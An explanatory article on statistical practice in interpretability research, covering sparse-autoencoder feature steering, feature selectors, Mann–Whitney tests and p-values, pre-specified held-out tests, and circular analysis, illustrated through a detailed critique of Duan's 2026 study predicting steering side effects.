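# Pre-specified held-out hypothesis tests in interpretability experiments, and how to read weak or one-axis results

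## Feature interventions, selectors and significance tests

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's outputs by what happens inside the network. In a feature intervention, one of the field's standard experiments, researchers change an internal component of a language model while it runs and measure how the output differs. A model has too many components to edit one by one, so researchers usually pick them by a rule, and then have to show that the rule picks better components than some alternative. They usually do this with a hypothesis test on held-out data, meaning components, prompts or models not used to build the rule. The test is pre-specified if the researchers fixed the outcome measures and the criterion for success before seeing those data.

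### Features and steering

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer and token position, it computes an activation, a vector h of hundreds or thousands of numbers that later layers use to score each possible next token. The individual coordinates of h are hard to interpret because each one tends to take part in many unrelated behaviours.

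A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations in a more readable form. In the standard version, which Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, set out, the rewriting takes two steps:

z = ReLU(W_E h + b_E)

ĥ = W_D z + b_D

The first step turns the activation h into a much longer list z, with ReLU replacing every negative entry with zero. The second step uses z to compute ĥ, an approximation of h. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the entries in z. The penalty drives most entries to zero, which is why the autoencoder is called "sparse". Each entry of z gives the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_D is that feature's direction d in activation space. A feature "fires" on a token when its entry is above zero.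 The full set of features is the SAE's dictionary.

Steering adds a multiple of one direction to the activation:

h' = h + αd

The number α scales the added vector, and the rest of the model then runs on h' instead of h. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, used α = 1.0 and edited only the last token of each text. Wang and colleagues multiplied α by a scale for each feature, such as its largest activation, so the same α can mean different steering strengths in different papers. In its simplest form, ablation removes the feature's own contribution, h' = h − zd, where z is that feature's activation. Ablation therefore changes nothing at a token where the feature does not fire, while steering adds the same vector whether or not it fires.

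### Selectors

The SAEs that Wang and colleagues trained have about 16,000 features each, and Duan used dictionaries of 32,000 and 128,000 features for Llama-3.1-8B. Steering each of 32,000 features on only 100 texts would take 3.2 million model runs, even at a single strength and layer. Researchers therefore use a selector, a rule that ranks or chooses features before the main intervention.

Many selectors use only activations. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) describes two of these. SAIF picks the features with the largest differences in how often they fire, and STA also accounts for how strongly they fire. Other selectors use the model's output. Wang and colleagues amplified each feature once in a low-compute trial and ranked features by how much the model's next-token distribution sharpened or flattened. They report steering scores 52.52%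 higher on average than with the best earlier output-based rule. Duan's selectors use properties that researchers can compute without a trial intervention, such as how close a feature's direction is to its neighbours.

### Correlation and intervention effect

Selecting features by activation is easy because it only requires running the model on ordinary text and recording which features fire. But *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues that activation evidence alone does not establish a causal contribution, which requires intervening on the feature and measuring the change. The SAE's training objective does not reward usefulness for steering either, as *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) also notes. Nor does interpretability guarantee good steering. Across 90 SAEs, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of only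 0.298 between how interpretable an SAE's features were and how well they steered. Ignoring ties, this means the two scores put a pair of SAEs in the same order about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, state the objection mathematically. Ordinary prompts produce only certain combinations of activations. An edit can push the activation in a direction in which it never varies across those prompts, so the observations don't show how the output would respond. Two models could agree on every observed prompt and still respond in opposite ways to the edit. So, in general, a score computed only from activations and outputs cannot determine the size or even the sign of an intervention's effect.

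In their smallest example, two coordinates of the activation always take the same value, and the output depends only on the second. The first coordinate then correlates perfectly with the output. A regression predicts that raising the first coordinate by one unit will raise the output by one unit, but raising it alone does not change the output.

The gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to the activation, does predict the effect, at least for small edits. Guo and colleagues define the *attribution* of an intervention as E[Δ(h)·∇F(h)], where Δ(h) is the edit, ∇F(h) is the gradient of the output F, and E is the average over prompts. Computing it takes full access to the model and one backward pass per prompt. They compared attribution with a linear probe, here a regression of the output on a feature's activation, in four pairings of a model with an SAE and on eleven tasks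 such as recalling capitals and adding numbers. When ablating a single feature changed the output, attribution had predicted the right direction in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe in 17–35%. The probe scored below chance in large part because it used only the final token, so it predicted no change for features that fired only earlier, and the scoring counted those predictions as misses.

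One case from Guo and colleagues illustrates the gap. Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that an association-based importance score ranked first changed the probability to 0.353, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd changed it to 0.403. They chose this case after their main analysis, using a rule that required a contrast in favour of attribution, so it is weak evidence.

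The held-out comparison of selectors is stronger evidence. Feature sets chosen by attribution had larger ablation effects on held-out prompts than sets chosen by correlation, rank test or regression coefficient, in all 28 combinations of model and task. Their advantage over the importance score from the Turkish case was uncertain, with an interval that included zero. The researchers also designed this comparison after seeing their aggregate results, though before running it. A larger effect is not necessarily a better one. When the researchers steered at five times a feature's maximum activation, the gradient's predictions were off by more than half for most features that the importance score had selected. Claims about what features do therefore still depend on steering them, whichever kind of selector supplies the candidates.

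Steering a feature can have the intended effect but also garble the text or disturb unrelated features, so researchers often judge the outcome on more than one axis, meaning a property with its own measure. Wang and colleagues used a steering score that combines three axes (presence of the concept, adherence to the instruction, and fluency). Duan measured two separately, namely how consistent the effect is across contexts and how many other features it disturbs relative to its size.

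### Testing a difference between two groups

Suppose a researcher uses a selector to pick four features expected to steer cleanly and four expected to steer messily. The researcher then steers the model with each one and gives it a stability score, where higher means a more consistent effect. The numbers below are invented.

| Stability score | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
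|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Predicted group | messy | messy | messy | clean | messy | clean | clean | clean |

Even a useless selector would sometimes produce a table like this by luck, with the clean group looking better. The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that there is no effect, which here means that both groups' scores come from the same distribution. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the *p-value* as the probability that the test statistic would be at least as large as the observed one if every assumption behind the calculation, including the null hypothesis, were correct.

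Duan compared predicted-clean with predicted-messy features using the Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the order of the scores and ignores the distances between them. Four clean and four messy features make 16 pairs. The clean feature scores higher in 15 of them, and in the other it scores 0.55 against the messy feature's 0.57. The statistic U is the smaller of the two counts, 15 and 1, so U = 1. The ranks also give U = 1, because the clean group's ranks add up to 4 + 6 + 7 + 8 = 25, which is 1 below the highest possible sum, 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 = 26.

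The p-value comes from counting arrangements. There are 70 ways to assign four of the eight ranks to the clean group, all equally likely if the null hypothesis is true. Only two give the clean group a rank sum of 25 or more. Two others are equally extreme in the opposite direction, where the messy group has the higher ranks. A *two-sided* test counts extremes in both directions and gives p = 4/70, or about 0.057. A *one-sided* test counts only those in the predicted direction and gives p = 2/70, or about 0.029.

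By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is at most 0.05. The eight scores in the table are therefore significant on a one-sided test but not on a two-sided one. A one-sided test is legitimate when the question has a direction, but the researcher has to choose it before seeing the data and cannot then claim an effect in the other direction. The 0.05 threshold rests only on habit. Wasserstein and Lazar open *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, the American Statistical Association's guidance, with a statistician's complaint that colleges teach 0.05 because journals use it, and that people use it because colleges taught it to them. Researchers still have to keep the threshold fixed because, as Greenland and colleagues stress, it is part of the study's design, while the p-value is a result. The 5% also applies to a single test, so a study that runs several has to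 correct for their number.

*Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research* points out that the Mann–Whitney test always gives a p-value above 0.05 when there are seven or fewer observations in total, however far apart the groups are. Four against four is the smallest equal split that can reach significance on a two-sided test, and only when every clean feature scores higher than every messy one (p = 2/70). *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies* notes that the test can also return a small p-value when two groups have equal medians and differ only in spread.

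*Power* is the probability, before the study, that the test will reach significance if an effect of a stated size is real. For the four-against-four design, it is the chance of complete separation. If scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, and the clean group's true average is one standard deviation higher, that chance is about 14%, so about six in seven such experiments would miss a substantial effect.

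A *confidence interval* gives the range of effect sizes that remain plausible. Greenland and colleagues describe the 95% interval as the effect sizes that would give p > 0.05 if each were tested. In the example, there are 16 differences between a clean score and a messy score. Their median, 0.08, estimates how much more stable the clean features are. The interval runs from the smallest difference, −0.02, to the largest, 0.17, because the two-sided test does not reject effect sizes in that range. Its confidence level is about 97%, since the test cannot hit 95% exactly with so few features. The interval includes zero, consistent with p = 0.057, but it also includes effects twice as large as the estimate. Over many valid studies, about 97% of intervals built this way would contain the true value, but this does not mean that this particular interval has a 97% probability of containing it.

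People misread p-values far more often than they miscalculate them. The 0.057 in the example was calculated on the assumption that luck alone was at work, so it cannot be the probability that luck alone produced the table, or that the selector is useless. A p-value above 0.05 does not rule out an effect, and an effect with a p-value below 0.05 may still be small or unimportant. A small p-value can also arise because an assumption other than the null hypothesis is wrong, for example when a researcher ran several analyses and reported the one that came out best. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how more than 15,000 students, researchers and professionals interpret these quantities. They found such errors in every group, including people who teach research methods. Reporting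 intervals instead of p-values reduced some of the errors, but the rates stayed high.

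## A study that predicted which features would steer cleanly

In a study published in June 2026, Duan tested whether researchers can tell before steering which SAE features will have messy side effects. Duan first steered 300 features in each of four language models, measured the side effects, and fitted a regression that predicts them from properties available without steering. Duan then used the regression to pick new features that should steer cleanly or messily, and tested whether they did.

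The four models are GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Duan used published SAEs, which are of three types. GPT-2 and Pythia have the standard ReLU type. Gemma's SAE sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero (JumpReLU), and Llama's keeps only a fixed number of the largest entries (TopK). Because the SAE type changes along with the model, a difference between the Gemma and Llama results could come from either.

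### The two axes

Duan steered the models on passages of 48 tokens from Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For passage i, the model computes a list of scores ℓᵢ, one for each possible next token. With feature f steered, it computes a different list, ℓᵢ⁽ᶠ⁾. The effect of steering on that passage is the difference between the two:

Δℓᵢ = ℓᵢ⁽ᶠ⁾ − ℓᵢ

Stability compares each passage's effect with m, the average effect over all n passages:

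stability = (1/n) Σ |cos(Δℓᵢ, m)|

The cosine is 1 when two effects point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, and steering has the effects (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) on three passages. The average effect is (2/3, 1/3), their cosines with it are 0.89, 0.89 and 0.45, and the stability is 0.75. The stability would be 1 if the third effect were also (1, 0), but it would also be 1 if the third effect were (−1, 0), the reverse of the others, because the formula ignores the cosine's sign. Duan also computed a signed version, which would be 0.33 when the third effect is reversed.

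To measure collateral, Duan used a second SAE at a later layer. In Llama, for example, Duan steered at layer 16 and read the consequences at layer 20, on a panel of 1,024 features. C is the average number of panel features whose activation changes by more than 0.05, and E is the average size of the effect on the token scores:

E = (1/n) Σ ‖Δℓᵢ‖

collateral per effect = C / (E + ε)

Without the division by E, a feature that does nothing would score as the cleanest. The constant ε only prevents division by zero. Llama's predicted-clean features scored 0.209 with an average effect of 12.8, so steering one of them disturbed roughly 2.7 of the 1,024 panel features. The score does not count changes that the second SAE does not represent, which Duan lists as a limitation.

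The selector needs a single ranking, so Duan combined the two axes into one score:

Q = Z(stability) − Z(log(1 + collateral per effect))

Z converts a value into standard deviations above or below the average feature, which puts the axes on a common scale, and the logarithm limits the influence of a few features with very high collateral. Because Q adds the axes together, a feature can score well by excelling on only one. A feature that is two standard deviations better than average on stability and average on collateral has Q = 2, the same as a feature that is one standard deviation better on both. A selector trained on Q can therefore pick features with high Q, as Duan trained it to, and still improve only one axis.

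### Predicting side effects from 300 features

Duan's predictors fall into a few families:

- Decoder geometry describes the feature's direction d. It includes the length of d and its *crowding*, the average absolute cosine between d and the nearest other directions in the dictionary.
- The direct-logit footprint is the vector d·W_U, where W_U is the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores. It approximates what the feature would do to the output if no later layer intervened.
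- Activation statistics record how often and how strongly the feature fires on ordinary text.
- Co-activation statistics record which other features fire at the same time.

Duan grouped these predictors into sets and compared the sets. The "full no-magnitude" set leaves out only the measures of how strongly the feature fires, because Duan wanted to know whether the other properties beat a simple baseline of activation strength. It has 22 predictors in the first three models and 16 in Llama. The geometry-only set has six in the first three models and five in Llama.

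The regression is a ridge regression, which predicts an outcome y as a weighted sum of the predictors x. It chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ (y − w·x)² + λ‖w‖²

The second term penalises large weights, which keeps the fit stable when predictors overlap, as several of these do. Duan checked the predictions by five-fold cross-validation, fitting the regression on 240 of the 300 features, predicting the other 60, and rotating until every feature had been predicted by a regression fitted without it. The score is the rank correlation between predicted and measured values.

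The full no-magnitude set of predictors had correlations with the raw collateral count C of 0.56 in GPT-2, 0.61 in Pythia, 0.38 in Gemma and 0.63 in Llama. Its correlations with absolute stability, the version the second stage uses, were 0.55, 0.59, 0.03 and 0.36 respectively. Before the held-out stage began, the predictors therefore barely predicted Gemma's absolute stability, although they did predict its signed stability (0.40).

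Duan summarises this stage by averaging, over eight outcomes, how much the full no-magnitude set improved on a regression that used only firing frequency. The average gains were 0.39 for GPT-2, 0.42 for Pythia, 0.19 for Gemma and 0.45 for Llama. These averages are not quite comparable, because Llama's eight outcomes differ from the other models'. Only Llama's include the size of the steering effect, where the gain was 0.76. Averaging over only the five outcomes that all the models share, which Duan does not do, gives 0.36, 0.43, 0.15 and 0.48 in the same order, so Llama still has the largest gain and Gemma the smallest.

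The best single predictor also changed from model to model. In GPT-2 it was crowding, with features in crowded parts of the dictionary disturbing more other features (a correlation of 0.47). In Pythia, crowded features were less stable (−0.36), but the direct-logit footprint predicted collateral better than crowding did. The footprint was also the best predictor of collateral in Llama (0.46), while in Gemma the best predictor was the length of the encoder vector, which correlated with signed stability at 0.35. Picking the strongest of many correlations exaggerates its strength, and in each of the first three models Duan had 224 pairs of predictor and main outcome to pick from. But these correlations are too strong to be a product of that search. Even the weakest of them, Gemma's, has a p-value of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻⁸ when multiplied by 224 to correct for the number of pairs.

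In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that features in crowded neighbourhoods also tended to be easier to steer, meaning that they needed less steering strength to raise a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. The rank correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, −0.29 at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, and about −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. Their explanation is that a push along one direction also pushes its close neighbours, which helps when the neighbours promote the same behaviour. The same mechanism could produce the side effects that Duan found in GPT-2, so the features that are easiest to steer may also cause more side effects. But Khan and colleagues left side effects to future work, so their study does not replicate Duan's.

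### The held-out stage

For the second stage, Duan took features outside the 300, computed their predictors and ranked them by predicted Q. The top-ranked features formed the predicted-clean group, the bottom-ranked features formed the predicted-messy group, and a random sample served as a control. Each group had 25 to 32 features. Duan also restricted the candidates so that the groups would have similar predicted effect sizes, though the actual sizes still differed somewhat in Pythia and Gemma. Duan then steered every selected feature on fresh passages from Wikitext's validation split, using 512 passages for GPT-2 and Pythia and 256 for Gemma and Llama.

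The ranking seems to have covered a short list of candidates rather than the whole dictionary. Duan publishes the selected features' ID numbers, and in Pythia three selectors filled 270 places with only 117 different features. A predicted-clean group of 30 was therefore probably roughly the best quarter of a shortlist. Picking the best 30 from all of Pythia's roughly 32,000 features would be a harder task for the selector, and a researcher who tried it could see a larger gain or find that the predictions fail at the extremes.

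Duan compared the clean and messy groups on each axis with a two-sided Mann–Whitney test and turned the two p-values into a verdict. The verdict is strong if the groups differ significantly (p < 0.05) on both axes, partial if they differ on exactly one, and weak if they differ on neither. The rule uses raw p-values, without correction for the number of tests. These are the results for the main selector in each model:

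| Model | Main selector | Features per group | Stability, clean vs messy (higher is cleaner) | p | Collateral per effect, clean vs messy (lower is cleaner) | p | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | geometry only | 32 | 0.610 vs 0.538 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.486 vs 4.010 | 0.020 | strong |
| Pythia-70M | full no-magnitude | 30 | 0.879 vs 0.803 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.682 vs 0.707 | 0.62 | partial (stability) |
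| Gemma-2-2B | full no-magnitude | 25 | 0.174 vs 0.214 | 0.13 | 0.433 vs 0.450 | 0.0018 | partial (collateral) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | full no-magnitude | 25 | 0.220 vs 0.212 | 0.28 | 0.209 vs 0.281 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | partial (collateral) |

Only GPT-2 improved significantly on both axes. The clean group had the better average in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was stability in Gemma, where the clean features were less stable than the messy ones, though not significantly. That fits the first stage, in which the predictors could not rank Gemma's features by absolute stability. In Llama, the predictors did better in the first stage on collateral per effect than on absolute stability (0.47 against 0.36), and only collateral improved significantly in the second. Pythia's lack of a significant improvement in collateral was harder to foresee. The regression had predicted the raw count well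 there, but the first-stage outcomes Duan lists for Pythia do not include the count divided by effect size, the measure that determines the verdict.

Because the test uses only the order of the scores, similar gaps between the averages in the table can have very different p-values. For collateral, the clean group's average is about 4% lower than the messy group's in both Pythia and Gemma, yet the p-values are 0.62 and 0.0018. Under the usual normal approximation, and assuming that the ranks differ in the same direction as the averages, these p-values imply that the clean feature had the lower collateral in about 54% of clean-messy pairs in Pythia and about 76% in Gemma. Gemma's selector sorted the features fairly reliably, but the differences between them were small, so a researcher who used it to choose features could expect a real but slight reduction in collateral.

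The same conversion gives 84% for GPT-2's stability and 67% for its collateral, so the "strong" verdict covers one very clear result and one moderate one.

Duan also tested other selectors in every model except GPT-2. Across the nine combinations of model and selector in the main experiments, one verdict was strong, six were partial and two were weak. The nine tests are not independent. In Pythia, for example, the full no-magnitude selector and a selector based only on the direct-logit footprint shared 20 of their 30 predicted-clean features, so it is unsurprising that both showed an effect on stability. Duan later repeated the Llama experiment with a dictionary four times as wide, and the full no-magnitude selector had no significant effect on either axis.

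### What "fixed in advance" rests on

Duan writes that the verdicts follow "a rule fixed in advance" and calls the two axes pre-specified, but the only evidence for this is Duan's own statement. The paper's reproducibility section links to a code repository but not to a registered plan, and no public record of the rule dated before the held-out runs has been found. The study therefore doesn't count as pre-registered in the strict sense.

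The repository provides little evidence about the dates. Its link goes to an anonymising service that hides authors' names during peer review, and the repository leaves out the generated result files. Guilloteau (2025), in *Sharing Code in a Double-blind Way with Software-Heritage*, warns that such links do not last and recommends Software Heritage, a public archive of source code. The archive's full link shows when the programmers committed the code, and a shortened link hides this from reviewers. If Duan had archived the selection and testing scripts before the held-out runs, readers could now check the order of events, and the review could still have been anonymous.

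The wording of the rule also varies between sections. In the results section, a verdict is strong if the groups "differ" significantly on both axes and partial if they differ significantly on one. In the methods section, a verdict is strong if the clean group is significantly better on both axes and partial if it "is better on one axis", with no mention of significance. Taken literally, the results wording would count a significant difference in the wrong direction as a success, and the methods wording would make almost any result at least partial. Neither problem affects the four verdicts in the table, and Duan's labels make sense only if a partial verdict needs a significant improvement. Still, writing a dated protocol would have required choosing one wording.

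Readers can easily miss that a stated rule was applied loosely. Before their analysis, Khan and colleagues required at least half of the features in a condition to reach the refusal threshold. They then classed layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B as failing their criteria, calling it borderline, although 54% of its features had reached the threshold. Readers can notice this mismatch because the criterion is a number.

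A larger gap in Duan's account concerns the selectors. The main selector is geometry-only in GPT-2 and the full no-magnitude set in the other three models. Duan describes the main-selector comparisons as pre-specified but reports no held-out test of the full no-magnitude set in GPT-2. Duan may well have chosen geometry-only for GPT-2 because geometry was especially informative there in the first stage. That would be legitimate if Duan made the choice before steering the held-out features, since the first stage used different ones. The choice of main selector matters for Gemma, whose verdict is partial with the full no-magnitude set but weak with geometry-only, the one selector Duan tested in all four models. With geometry-only, the verdict is strong for GPT-2 and partial for Pythia and Llama.

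Duan added Llama after evaluating the first three models, to see whether the approach would extend to a larger and newer one. One appendix still describes the Llama results as kept out of the main text, where they now appear throughout, so the paper evidently grew in stages, and any original plan probably did not include Llama. But the late addition may make the Llama verdict more trustworthy than the others. If Duan had already applied the rule to three models, he had less freedom to adjust it for the fourth. He could still choose the model, the layers and the main selector, and decide whether to publish the result.

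The verdicts offer some indirect support for Duan's account. Duan measured eleven outcomes for each group but used only two to determine the verdict. A researcher who wrote the rule after seeing the results could have defined success as a significant improvement on at least one axis, and all four models would have passed. Under Duan's rule, only one of the four fully passed. This makes it less likely that Duan designed the rule to make the results look good, but it doesn't establish when Duan wrote the rule or whether Duan chose the stability measure before seeing the data.

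## What a held-out test protects against and what it does not

In the second stage, Duan steered features and used passages that had played no part in fitting the regression. Without that separation, luck alone could have produced an impressive result. The more candidates a researcher measures, the better the best of them will look, even if none is any good.

### How selection creates false findings

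Steering the same feature on the same passage gives essentially the same output every time, so the chance variation in a feature's score comes from the choice of passages. The score is an average over a sample of passages, and another sample would give a slightly different average. The standard error is the typical size of this sampling error.

Suppose a researcher steers 300 features that have no true effect on the outcome. If the sampling errors are independent and normally distributed, each score, measured in standard errors, is a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero. The expected value of the highest score is

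E[max] = ∫ x · 300 φ(x) Φ(x)²⁹⁹ dx ≈ 2.9

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the probability that a single draw falls below x. A researcher who tests the winning feature as if it had been the only candidate gets a two-sided p-value of about 0.004. On new passages, the same feature will average zero, because the luck that put it first does not carry over. Searching more widely strengthens the illusion, though slowly. The best of 32,000 useless features, the size of the smaller Llama dictionary, would average about 4.1 standard errors.

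Comparing groups makes the problem worse. If the researcher uses a Mann–Whitney test to compare the 30 highest of the 300 scores with the 30 lowest, the p-value is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, even though no feature truly differs from any other. Because the researcher picked the groups using the same scores, every score in the top group is higher than every score in the bottom group, and the p-value is 2 divided by the number of ways to choose 30 items from 60.

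Real effects also measure smaller on new data. If true effects vary between features as much as the sampling errors do, the best of 300 will measure about 4.1 standard errors on the data used to choose it, and about half of that will be luck. On new passages it will average about 2.0. A weaker held-out result is therefore normal and does not mean the original finding was false.

Choosing features is only one way in which selection enters an intervention study:

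- **Feature.** The researcher steers many features and reports the ones that worked.
- **Layer.** SAEs exist for many layers of the same model, and steering may look cleaner at one than at another.
- **Strength.** A small α may do nothing and a large one may garble the text, so researchers usually try several.
- **Prompt set.** An effect may appear on one collection of prompts and not on another.
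- **Judge.** When the outcome is the quality of generated text, a person or another language model has to grade it, and a different judge may give different grades.
- **Exclusion.** Researchers drop features or passages that seem unsuitable. Duan left out features that fired almost never or almost always. A rule like this is harmless if the researcher applies it before steering, but not if the researcher invents it after seeing which features spoil the result.

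A researcher who tries three layers, four strengths, three prompt sets, two judges and two exclusion rules has 144 versions of the experiment for each feature. These versions share much of their data, so the best result is less inflated than the best of 144 independent experiments would be. But a reader who sees only that result cannot tell how inflated it is.

### Circular analysis and data splitting

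Neuroscientists ran into this problem earlier, because a brain scan produces far more measurements than anyone can analyse in detail. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) warned that selecting among noisy measurements can make an otherwise sound analysis circular. They call this mistake "double dipping", "the use of the same dataset for selection and selective analysis". When they applied widely used analyses to pure noise, they found spurious effects.

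Selecting data using one comparison can also distort a different comparison. A simulation on the website of MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, has a region that responds equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. The analyst outlines the region by picking the locations where the response to A exceeds the response to D. This favours locations where noise happened to raise the response to A, but not locations where it raised the response to B, so A appears to exceed B with p < 0.01. The false difference disappears when the analyst uses independent data to outline the region.

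The same thing can happen with collateral per effect. Because the measure divides by the size of the steering effect, a feature can score well when chance inflates its measured effect. A researcher who picks features by this ratio and then uses the same passages to report that they also have strong effects is double dipping.

Grouping can also be circular. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example in which a manipulation does not change neurons' overall firing rate. When the researchers split the neurons by their activity before the manipulation, they find that the quiet ones became more active and the active ones quieter. Noise alone would produce this pattern, because a neuron whose first measurement was low partly by chance will usually measure higher the next time.

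Selecting and testing on the same data is safe when the selection is independent of the test result under the null hypothesis. For example, the length of a feature's decoder direction depends only on the SAE's weights, so a researcher can rank features by length and test them on any passages without circularity, provided the researcher did not try several such properties first and keep the best.

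When the selection depends on the outcome, researchers can divide the data at random, make every choice on one part, and run the test on the other. Chance variation that raised a feature's score in the first part does not affect its score in the second, so the p-value keeps its ordinary meaning. Splitting the data makes the test less precise. With half the passages, the standard error grows by a factor of √2, so an effect that would lie 3 standard errors from zero in the full data lies only 2.1 from zero in half of it. Interpretability researchers can often avoid this loss of precision by running the model on new passages instead of dividing the old ones.

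In the first stage, Duan used cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the data. This stops the regression from scoring well by memorising its training features, but it doesn't correct for choosing between regressions. Duan compared seven sets of predictors, and the best set's cross-validated score will tend to be slightly too high. A fresh test of the chosen set, like the one in the second stage, removes that bias.

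### Using the held-out data more than once

A held-out set protects the test only while the researcher's choices do not depend on it. Suppose a researcher keeps revising a useless selector and tests each version on fresh features. If no version is any better, the chance that at least one of k attempts reaches p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 23% for five attempts and 64% for twenty.

Going back to the same held-out features can be worse, because the researcher can build each attempt on the results of earlier ones. Suppose 20 predictors have no relation to how cleanly features steer and are also uncorrelated with one another. The researcher checks each against the held-out features, notes only whether its correlation with the outcome is positive or negative, and flips the sign of the negative ones. Each correlation is then about 0.8 standard errors above zero on average, which is unremarkable.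 But if the researcher adds the 20 predictors together into a new selector, its expected score on the same features is

(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z₂₀|) / √20 ≈ 0.8 × √20 ≈ 3.6

where each z is one predictor's correlation in standard errors. That corresponds to a p-value below 0.001. Twenty yes-or-no answers from the held-out set have turned noise into a highly significant result, and on new features the selector would do no better than chance.

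Researchers seldom do this deliberately. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes double dipping spread over months, in which researchers alternate between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests until they lose track of which came first. The simplest safeguard is to use the held-out set once, after making every other choice. Researchers who need several looks can leave some of the data untouched until the last one, or report every attempt so that readers can account for how many there were. Duan reports all nine verdicts from the main experiments, so readers can account for at least those.

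A whole field can also overuse its test data. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) uses GPT-2-small because the original studies of three earlier methods had used it. Methods that did badly on GPT-2-small may never have been published. Another success on that model is therefore weaker evidence than a success on a model that was not used to develop the method.

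### New passages, new features and new models

What a successful test supports depends on what the researcher held out.

If only the passages are new, the result supports the claim that the features in the study would behave similarly on more text from the same source. It does not support a claim about the selector, because the researcher may have tuned the selector on those features. The source of the text also limits how far the result generalizes. Duan used only Wikipedia passages, so the results are weak evidence about steering in a conversation or in computer code.

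Testing on new features supports a claim about the selector, at least for the dictionary used to fit it. In this kind of test, each feature counts as one observation, however many passages the researcher runs. The main Llama comparison has 12,800 steered outputs from 50 features and 256 passages, but adding passages only measures the same 50 features more precisely. A test that treated the outputs as independent could give a p-value far too small. Duan avoids this by computing one score per feature before testing.

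Held-out features can also be less new than they look. Some dictionary directions lie close together, and if a held-out feature nearly duplicates a training feature, predicting its side effects partly means recalling those of the training feature. A stricter split would keep features with nearby directions in the same set.

A claim about language models in general has to be tested on new models. Duan fitted a separate regression for each of the four models, so the study never tested whether a selector fitted on some models works unchanged on another. Such a selector might well fail, since the best single predictor differed from model to model. Duan claims only "method-level transfer", where the same procedure works again in another model, and not "mechanism-level transfer", where the same predictors matter in every model.

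Models are also much scarcer than passages or features. Suppose a selector succeeded on all four models in a random sample of language models. A true success rate as low as 47% would still be compatible with that result at the 95% confidence level, because 0.47⁴ is about 0.05.

### False findings that survive a split

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found locations in its brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis did not correct for the number of locations tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to neural networks. If a method still finds an explanation in an untrained network with random weights, then finding one in a trained network is weak evidence that the explanation reflects what the network learned.

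The paper's simplest example is close to the original. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a randomly initialised BERT, an early language model from Google. At each layer, they found the directions along which the activations varied most and correlated each direction with whether the review was positive. Some correlations had p < 0.05. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they do not expect the correlations to remain significant after correction. A test on new sentences should expose these false findings too.

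Another of their experiments passes a held-out test and is still misleading. The researchers trained linear probes to predict sentiment from each layer of the trained BERT, using 1,000 sentences and ten-fold cross-validation. The probes beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer. The researchers then repeated the procedure on 100 copies of BERT with fresh random weights and calculated

p = (1 + b) / (100 + 1)

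where b is the number of random copies whose probes did at least as well as the trained model's. No layer of the trained model was significantly better than the random copies. The likely reason is that random layers scramble the words of a review without erasing them, so a probe can still detect words like "terrible". The accuracy on held-out sentences was real, but it was not evidence that BERT had learned to represent sentiment. Nor did the experiment show that BERT had learned nothing about sentiment, since its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers.

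In other tasks, the random networks explained part of the result. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better on the trained BERT than on random copies, but only in the middle layers. For Pythia-160M, the researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's word embeddings, which it looks up before its first layer runs, already explained about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The trained layers had therefore learned something about geography, but if the researchers had compared the model only with random guessing, they would have attributed to those layers information that was already in the embeddings.

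A researcher could run a similar control for Duan's selectors by steering the features of an SAE trained on a random network and checking whether the same properties predict side effects there. If they did, the selectors could still be useful for choosing features, but the predictions would reflect how directions overlap in a large dictionary rather than anything the model had learned.

Splitting the data also does not show whether another sample would have led to the same finding. This is a particular problem in circuit discovery, where researchers look for the small set of connections, or edges, that a model uses for a task. A common method, EAP-IG, estimates how much the output would change if the signal along an edge came from an altered prompt. It averages these estimates over many prompts, and the edges with the largest averages form the circuit.

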